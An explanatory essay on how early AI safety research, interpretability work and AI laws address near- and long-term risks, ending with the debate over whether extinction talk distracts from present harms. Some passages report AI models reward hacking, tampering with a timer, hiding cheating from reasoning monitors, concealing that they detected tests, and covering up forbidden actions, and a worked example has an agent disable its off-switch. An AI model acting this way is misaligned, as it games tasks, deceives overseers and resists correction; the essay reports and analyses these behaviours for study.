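Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" because they thought that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They chose problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and expected these to become more important as AI systems grew more capable and acted with less supervision. The work was useful for distant AI partly because it did not depend on guesses about what such systems would be like.

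**Reward hacking**, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, was known before 2016. In one earlier experiment, an automated design process meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases had common causes and that more complex systems would find more ways to do this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this and several other problems into small computer games. Two standard learning systems became good at earning the reward they could see, but failed the tests of whether they had done what the designers intended.

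The prediction has held up well. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, in one case by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. Copies of Claude also cheated in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on automated alignment research. Developers now look for this behaviour and train against it, but they have not eliminated it.

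Some of the solutions suggested in 2016 have run into difficulties that Amodei and colleagues anticipated. One of these solutions was the "trip wire", a weakness that developers deliberately leave in a system to catch an AI that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough AI might recognise the trap and avoid it. Current models do sometimes recognise tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

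**Scalable oversight** is the problem of supervising a system when properly checking its work takes too long to do often. Amodei and colleagues suggested checking a small sample carefully and training a model to predict the results for the rest. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, helped develop nearly the same method in the 2017 research on human comparisons. It made oversight practical for work that people can judge quickly.

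Training a reward model on human preferences does not help much when people cannot tell which answer is better, because the model learns their mistakes too. This is now the harder part of supervising AI systems, which write long programs and do research that few people have time to check. The best supervision method from an April 2026 experiment did not clearly help in Anthropic's production systems.

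### Anthropic's change of direction

Developers can also supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. In 2025 OpenAI found that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

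For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued a long-term plan to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. In 2021 its researchers compared this to recovering the source code of a finished program. They hoped the work might reveal safety problems in powerful models not yet built, according to a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

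On December 3, 2026, the team announced that it had changed its priorities substantially over the past year and now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing, so monitoring their internals has become more urgent. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

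The team has also found it difficult to explain a network completely, but translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude using a method that trains two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

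This training does not directly require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers check important findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring the results. Others remain ambitious. testingthewaters reports that the company Goodfire argues that the individual units of a language model are easier to understand than people had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92 per cent of certain units' activity increased the model's error by only 2.9 per cent. It is unclear whether the leading companies' unpublished designs would give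 similar results.

These changes fit Ord's point about nearsightedness, but they do not show that the earlier work was wasted. Anthropic could redirect an experienced team quickly because it had spent years building one, and that benefit did not require a complete explanation.

### The mathematics of idealised agents

Another group of researchers studied imaginary agents that have exact goals and reason perfectly, or nearly so. The main organisation doing this work was MIRI, whose researcher Benja Fallenstein led a project that won a grant in 2015. One aim was a better mathematical model of a corrigible system, meaning one that would not resist correction.

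An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if its programmers switch it off, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they will. The agent expects 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. If the programmers offer it 10 points for being switched off, it has no reason to keep the switch working, and if they offer any more, it has a reason to get itself switched off.

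Another 2015 project examined agents that improve themselves. Imagine an agent that takes an action only after proving it safe, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule. The agent needs to know that anything the successor proves is true. For each statement *P*, it therefore has to establish

*"P is provable" implies P*

But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that a consistent formal system of this kind can prove this implication only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve one that uses weaker rules, but that successor could in turn approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Researchers had found partial solutions on paper, and the project planned to turn them into working software.

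This research has had much less use in deployed AI. Companies train chatbots as neural networks on huge amounts of text and on feedback, rather than giving them an explicit goal and a set of rules for proving things. Nobody can read off exactly what goals, if any, such a network has learned, so a theorem about an agent with a known goal is hard to apply to it. The research also had critics from the start. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, won a grant for a rival approach, in which a system changes itself in small, reversible steps and each change is tested against experience. They argued in their proposal that proofs depend on idealised assumptions that describe the real world badly.

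Defenders of the theory compare it to early work on spaceflight. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the motion of an ideal rocket:

*change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)*

Under the rocket equation, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second must start out about 20 times as heavy as it finishes to gain 9 kilometres per second. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, but engineers could use it to calculate how much fuel they would need 54 years before anyone launched a satellite. On this view, it is unsurprising that chatbot developers have little use for agent theory, which is meant to clarify what safety would require of far more capable systems. People will need to know that before they build one.

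The comparison with Tsiolkovsky supports doing some theory early, but he already had Newton's laws, which apply to every rocket. Agent theorists have to guess which mathematical description will fit a future AI system, and neural networks do not obviously fit the descriptions they use. MIRI has also lost confidence that the research can succeed in time, and in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

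### What a fair test would need

The early work that has proved most useful is the work researchers could test on real systems. Christiano and colleagues found out within weeks or months whether an idea worked. In Pong, for example, they saw that a system could exploit a reward model that had stopped receiving new human comparisons. The system learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Theorists had no comparable way to find their mistakes. But experimental research also produces visible results sooner, so it would look better after ten years even if theory eventually mattered more.

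Famous cases are a poor guide to how often early research succeeds. Many people have heard of the method behind ChatGPT, but very few remember the 2015 project on getting program-writing software to understand what its users meant. A fair test would start with a complete list of projects, such as the 37 that won grants, and have people who neither funded nor worked on them assess each one by standards chosen in advance.

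An assessment would also need a comparison group, because nobody has observed a world in which the work was not done. The 2015 competition offers a small one. About eight of the winning projects had been below the funding cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money. After their first year, six seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Assessors could compare these eight with the unsuccessful applicants who came closest to winning, to see whether the grants changed what people worked on. However, some of the eight might have received money anyway, and such small groups could reveal only a large effect.

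To judge whether the research should have waited, assessors would need more than a good comparison of applicants. They would have to estimate how much later each useful result would have appeared without the early work, and what the same effort would have achieved a few years later with better models to study. If early researchers made learning from human comparisons available two years sooner, they deserve credit for those two years, minus any harm from speeding up AI. Assessors should count trained people separately from papers. Amodei, for instance, served on the panel that reviewed the 2015 applications, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 research on comparisons, and now runs Anthropic, which may be the early work's largest benefit or its greatest harm, depending on one's view of the company.

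## Which horizon laws and government policies have addressed

Private donors paid for much of the early research on keeping human-level AI safe, and governments took longer to act. In 2016 the US government considered the possibility of superintelligent AI and decided it should have little effect on policy. Ten years later, the EU and three US states have laws about catastrophes that AI models might cause, including a model escaping its developer's control. These laws apply to models that companies are building and selling now, and nearly all their deadlines are days, months or a few years away.

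### The White House report of 2016

On October 12, 2016, the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council could draw on five public workshops and 161 written submissions.

The council distinguished "Narrow AI", systems for particular uses such as driving or recognising images, from "General AI", a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. General AI is close in meaning to human-level AI. The council thought it was at least decades away, and in a covering letter two senior White House officials called it very unlikely within 20 years.

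The council concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", though it did not call them baseless. It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, a claim that people still dispute. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on more advanced AI and how to manage it. Unlike Ng and Brooks, the council therefore wanted some long-term work to start immediately.

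The council was wary of forecasts. It cited a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than coin flips. It also noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. This record is a good reason not to base a law on a date, but it is an equally good reason to doubt the officials' own forecast, which looked 20 years ahead.

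Those 20 years end in 2036, and the forecast may still prove right. Most experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect a longer wait, while Lifland's group expects a much shorter one.

The council proposed watching for milestones rather than relying on a date. It wanted a federal subcommittee to report on them regularly to senior officials, and companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one soon. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several milestones, such as a robot doing all the routine housework that a person can, or a single method replacing several specialised ones. Another was progress on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. For example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single chatbot can now do all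 three of these language tasks, so AI has largely reached that milestone.

President Obama also favoured watching for benchmarks. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes an interview in which he imagined general AI approaching over three to five decades, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer-term threats. Like Etzioni's argument about canaries, Obama's view assumes a long lead time after the signal, which the milestones did not guarantee.

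The public submissions that MIRI collected gave widely differing advice. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language because nobody could quantify the risk. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI thought public funding could help researchers start early on building AI that shares its users' values, instead of reacting after serious problems had appeared. Bostrom's institute named four topics it considered ready for funding, including reward hacking and how to interrupt a system that has reasons to resist. The council took a middle position, accepting the case for research but rejecting the case for making superintelligence "the main driver of public policy".

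### The EU AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 was near-term regulation in the usual sense. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It banned a few uses and put others, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit, in a "high-risk" category with duties on testing, records and human supervision.

The EU AI Act's use-based approach works better for a program that only ranks job applicants than for a chatbot, which has no single intended use. After ChatGPT became popular, legislators added duties for developers of "general-purpose" models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act, which began by regulating uses, therefore came to cover capability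 as well. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, with its duties starting in stages, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The table lists the dates from the law firm Orrick's summary of the amendment, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), along with the earlier start date for the duties on general-purpose models.

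| What the rule covers | Main harms | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Poor documentation; for the most capable, large-scale risks | August 2, 2025 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Abuse of identifiable people and children | December 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated media, for systems sold before August 2026 | Deception | December 2, 2026 |
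| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | Unfair or unsafe decisions about people | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Injury | August 2, 2028 |
| AI systems for public authorities | As above | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. Still, in December 2026, most of the Act's duties for hiring software do not apply yet, while its duties for developers of the most capable models already do. This is the opposite of what we would expect if governments dealt with present uses first and advanced AI later.

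The main cause of the delay was preparation time. Companies need technical standards to show that they comply, and Orrick reports that problems with those standards contributed to the delay. The first high-risk duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal, and most of them will not apply to systems already on the market unless their makers substantially modify them. If rules for familiar products take this long, a government that waits for clear signs of human-level AI before drafting any rules will probably be late.

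The amendment also gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. These powers could outlast any particular model, so the office is one of the few parts of the Act that would be equally useful whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

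### The 2023 summit and the first safety institute

Heads of government began discussing catastrophic risk from AI in November 2023, when the UK hosted a safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration placed no binding duties on developers.

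The UK also set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff study how to keep AI under control and test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. They can test only models that exist, so testing lets them look ahead by about one generation of models. But the institute also keeps trained people in government, one of the benefits Ord expected from starting early.

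In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order days before the summit that required developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators continued to use the same threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on advanced AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder replacement, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

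All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later training. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take nearly four months. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

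- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

In 2016 the council described people losing control of AI as a "dystopian vision" familiar from science fiction. Nine years later, a company in California had to assess that risk. The definition requires a single incident, so it excludes slower harms, such as a model gradually entrenching inequality, however lasting the damage. The laws therefore cover only sudden cases of what Prunkl and Whittlestone call extreme impacts.

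The table compares the main duties, using the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same |
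| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

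A safety framework is a company's account of how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects the model from theft. Large developers must review their framework every year, publish any important change within 30 days and publish a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another schedule they arrange, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

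Those summaries address a problem the council anticipated in 2016. Companies regularly published their research then, but the council warned that officials would find it harder to follow progress if competition made companies secretive. It suggested that industry keep the government informed, which the states now require. However, most of the information goes only to officials. California and New York exempt the summaries and incident reports from public-records laws, and California's emergency office will publish only anonymous totals about incidents, starting in January 2027.

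None of the three laws requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The company must follow a framework that it writes itself. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details. Illinois goes furthest by requiring yearly audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary and an edited copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether the company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

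The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to qualify, and 0.002 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. If the laws work, it will probably be more through publicity and the fear of lawsuits than through the fines.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" also limits how much warning the reports can give. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft leads to death or injury. Loss of control over a model also counts only if somebody is hurt. Only one of the four kinds of incident, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, can give officials lead time. The developer must report such deception even if nobody is harmed, provided that it happened outside a test designed to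 provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's 72-hour deadline does not change that, but it could help officials contain an ongoing incident. Pozza, Scott and White, who summarise the RAISE Act for lawyers, call it a "marked departure" from California's 15 days. A company operating in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states' laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

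That standard may not last. Pozza and colleagues note that it conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law instead of many state ones. By its own terms, SB 53 will not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states would let companies meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, and Illinois would require those rules to include independent audits.

The legislators knew that their definitions would become outdated. They wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need new legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's office will suggest updates to its law every year from 2028. Regular reviews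 are a sensible way to regulate without knowing when human-level AI will arrive, because officials can respond to new evidence. They only work if states can change their laws quickly enough. Illinois passed an audit requirement in 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, the year after Lifland's group expects a superhuman AI researcher.

### Federal measures and the United Nations

The federal government moved faster in 2026, mostly without new legislation. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, citing the government's actions toward Anthropic and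 OpenAI. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

This gives the federal government more power over a release than any of the three states has. That power is also harder to assess, because the administration was still refusing in early November to publish information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Companies cannot plan for an export-control order that officials may issue or lift within weeks the way they can plan for SB 53, which they can read in advance.

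On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. As Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), an executive order of the same day told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, not just for AI far beyond human ability, without changing the legal definition. The council used the word in 2016 for a remote possibility, but it now covers ordinary software, so its appearance in a federal document is not evidence that officials are planning for the long term.

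The commitments concern the next two months. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors should therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due and a year before Illinois requires any auditors, although the companies' deadline is not legally binding.

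Governments have agreed on less internationally. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). That would be very fast compared with the EU's high-risk rules, and Guterres cannot compel any country to take part. If countries did agree on time, they would still have to set up the oversight body and pass their own laws, which could take much longer than writing the framework.

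### Plans that look decades ahead

Governments do sometimes plan over decades, but they do it mainly when they fund research. With its 2016 report the White House released a second document, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. NITRD, short for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development, is the programme through which the government manages its support for unclassified AI research. One paragraph concerns "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It calls for research on AI systems that might rewrite their own software, including ways to:

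- check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
- confine a system while people evaluate it;
- infer what users value;
- give a system values that provably survive its own changes to itself.

This is close to the long-term half of the agenda by Russell and colleagues, which the plan cites. It may be the clearest case of a government adopting the fifty-year question. But the paragraph sets no budget or date and makes no agency responsible. The National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified AI research in 2015 at about $1.1 billion and gave no separate figure for long-term safety.

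Later versions of the plan also took a long-term view. The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) attributes much of AI's benefit to decades of federal investment in basic research. The first strategy in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is to make long-term investments in "fundamental and responsible AI research". "Long-term" here describes how long the government is willing to wait for results. Most such research aims to make AI more capable or useful, and some of it may bring human-level AI closer without making it safer.

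A smaller provision of this sort in SB 53 creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let academic and other researchers study AI without depending on a company's machines. The consortium must deliver its design by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money. Such a cluster could support safety research for many years, but the law does not reserve any of it for that purpose.

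The rules for companies have much shorter horizons. The latest date in the amended EU timetable is August 2030. The longest periods in the state laws are for keeping records. In California and New York, a company that removes sensitive details from a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, a company must keep its full audit reports while the model is in use and for five years afterward. None of these laws requires a developer to assess what its models might be able to do in 2040 or to pay for research on controlling them.

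Governments spend some money on the longer horizon, but they seem to have made few firm commitments to it, and what they have written about it is mostly lists of topics. Some programmes fund safety research over several years, and others may support it under another name. For example, a grant for verifying aircraft software could produce methods that later help with human-level AI.

This gap matters little to someone who expects human-level AI by 2030, because work on a 20-year schedule would finish too late. It matters more on a broad timeline like Ord's, which gives a substantial chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2040. Companies are unlikely to fill the gap. The council observed in 2016 that firms invest too little in basic research because they pay all the costs while everyone shares the benefits. A company that expects to build human-level AI within a few years has even less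 reason to fund safety research that would be useful only if its forecast is wrong.

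## Whether long-term concerns compete with present ones

People already harmed by AI might reasonably ask what they would lose if governments and donors did more about long-term AI risks. The argument is mostly about two claims. The distraction claim is that talk of distant AI risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. The common-measures claim is that the same policies are right whichever harms someone worries about. Both could be true. A story about extinction could push one about biased hiring software off the front page, while a single reporting law could help with both problems.

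### The case against talking about distant risk

Baum (2016) quotes an early version of the distraction claim from Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, *Nature* told people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* responded to the editorial the following year.

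Müller and Spielkamp make the most careful version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists weigh them. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions, and many multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake.

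Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives. A project that cut the risk by one in a billion would then count as saving a million people, more than almost any project to help people today could save. Müller and Spielkamp point out that the probability in this calculation is a guess. They also object that the calculation leaves out rights, which are supposed to protect a person even when violating them would benefit others. They think work on present harms and work on distant harms could inform each other, but that this method will always rank distant harms higher.

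Müller and Spielkamp argue that long-term concerns have attracted money and influence. Open Philanthropy put $336 million into AI safety research. It also ran a fellowship that in 2022 placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI policy. AI companies can worry about extinction at no cost to their profits, because they lose nothing if AI stays controllable, and profits will no longer matter if it doesn't.

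The objection to the arithmetic is a good one against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and vast future populations. It has less force now that many forecasters expect human-level AI within years. Someone who thinks AI might kill people alive today doesn't need to count future generations to worry about it, and Bostrom left future generations out when he calculated when to build superintelligence.

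The $336 million shows that safety research received a lot of money, but not that work on present harms lost any. Baum argued that for people who rank problems by their effect on the far future, transformative AI competes with nuclear war and global warming, not with near-term AI. If a longtermist foundation stopped funding alignment research, it might well spend the money on preventing pandemics rather than auditing hiring software.

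### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years there and at OpenAI, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, public attention to AI risk surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit.

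Critics replied within days. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that constant talk of the end of the world had made the situation worse. Marcus nonetheless defended Coxon against false stories about Coxon's career and was glad that the warning had revealed what people inside the companies were thinking.

Others criticized extinction talk for different reasons. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that it attracts investment, because a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone sounds very valuable. Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that overstating what AI can do encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is reliable enough.

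Ball (2026) wrote in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Todd's check of recent forecasts gives these claims little support, at least on AI's abilities, where company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. However, predicting benchmark results well doesn't make someone an authority on human extinction.

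The mildest version of the claim that long-term concerns compete with present ones was about enforcement. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that discussion of new legal regimes should not distract from the laws that already apply to AI. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, quotes her in support of relying mainly on existing law. But Khan also wrote that officials could pursue new efforts while enforcing existing laws, so her position is closer to a warning about priorities than an objection to long-term work.

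These critics describe several ways in which extinction talk could do harm, and each needs its own evidence. The effect should show up in investment if Seymour is right, and in what hospitals and armies buy if Marcetic is right, even if the public stays just as worried about present harms. Researchers have directly tested only the simplest claim, that hearing about distant risk makes people care less about present harm.

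### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, on February 1, 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through the survey company Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

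Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

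Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

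The table shows the average effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
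|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
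| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. They also raised people's ratings of immediate harms in six of seven estimates, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

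The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and was not replicated in Study 3. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as 0.42. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. People in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, and half of Study 2's participants were British. Either difference might have affected the results, so a small loss of concern remains possible under some conditions.

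The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and in the University of Zurich's announcement Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the finding when it cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

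Reading five headlines once is also different from following months of news. And a rating scale lets people give every problem a high score, while a newspaper editor or a senator has to leave some problems out. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank harms and to sign a petition for responsible AI. These tasks come closer to a real choice, but the main text gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

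AI researchers also seem able to worry about both horizons. In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, more than half of respondents thought that false information, control of populations by authoritarian rulers and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most wanted safety research to have higher priority, but Grace's team did not ask what they would give up for it.

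### Lawmakers' time, research money and the news

In 2023, when human extinction from AI first became a common topic in the news, policymakers kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as safety tests. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned the same month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

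The Bletchley Park summit fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk were about catastrophic or related dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British organisers said existing national and international processes were a better place to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if senior politicians give those processes as much time, which is hard to check.

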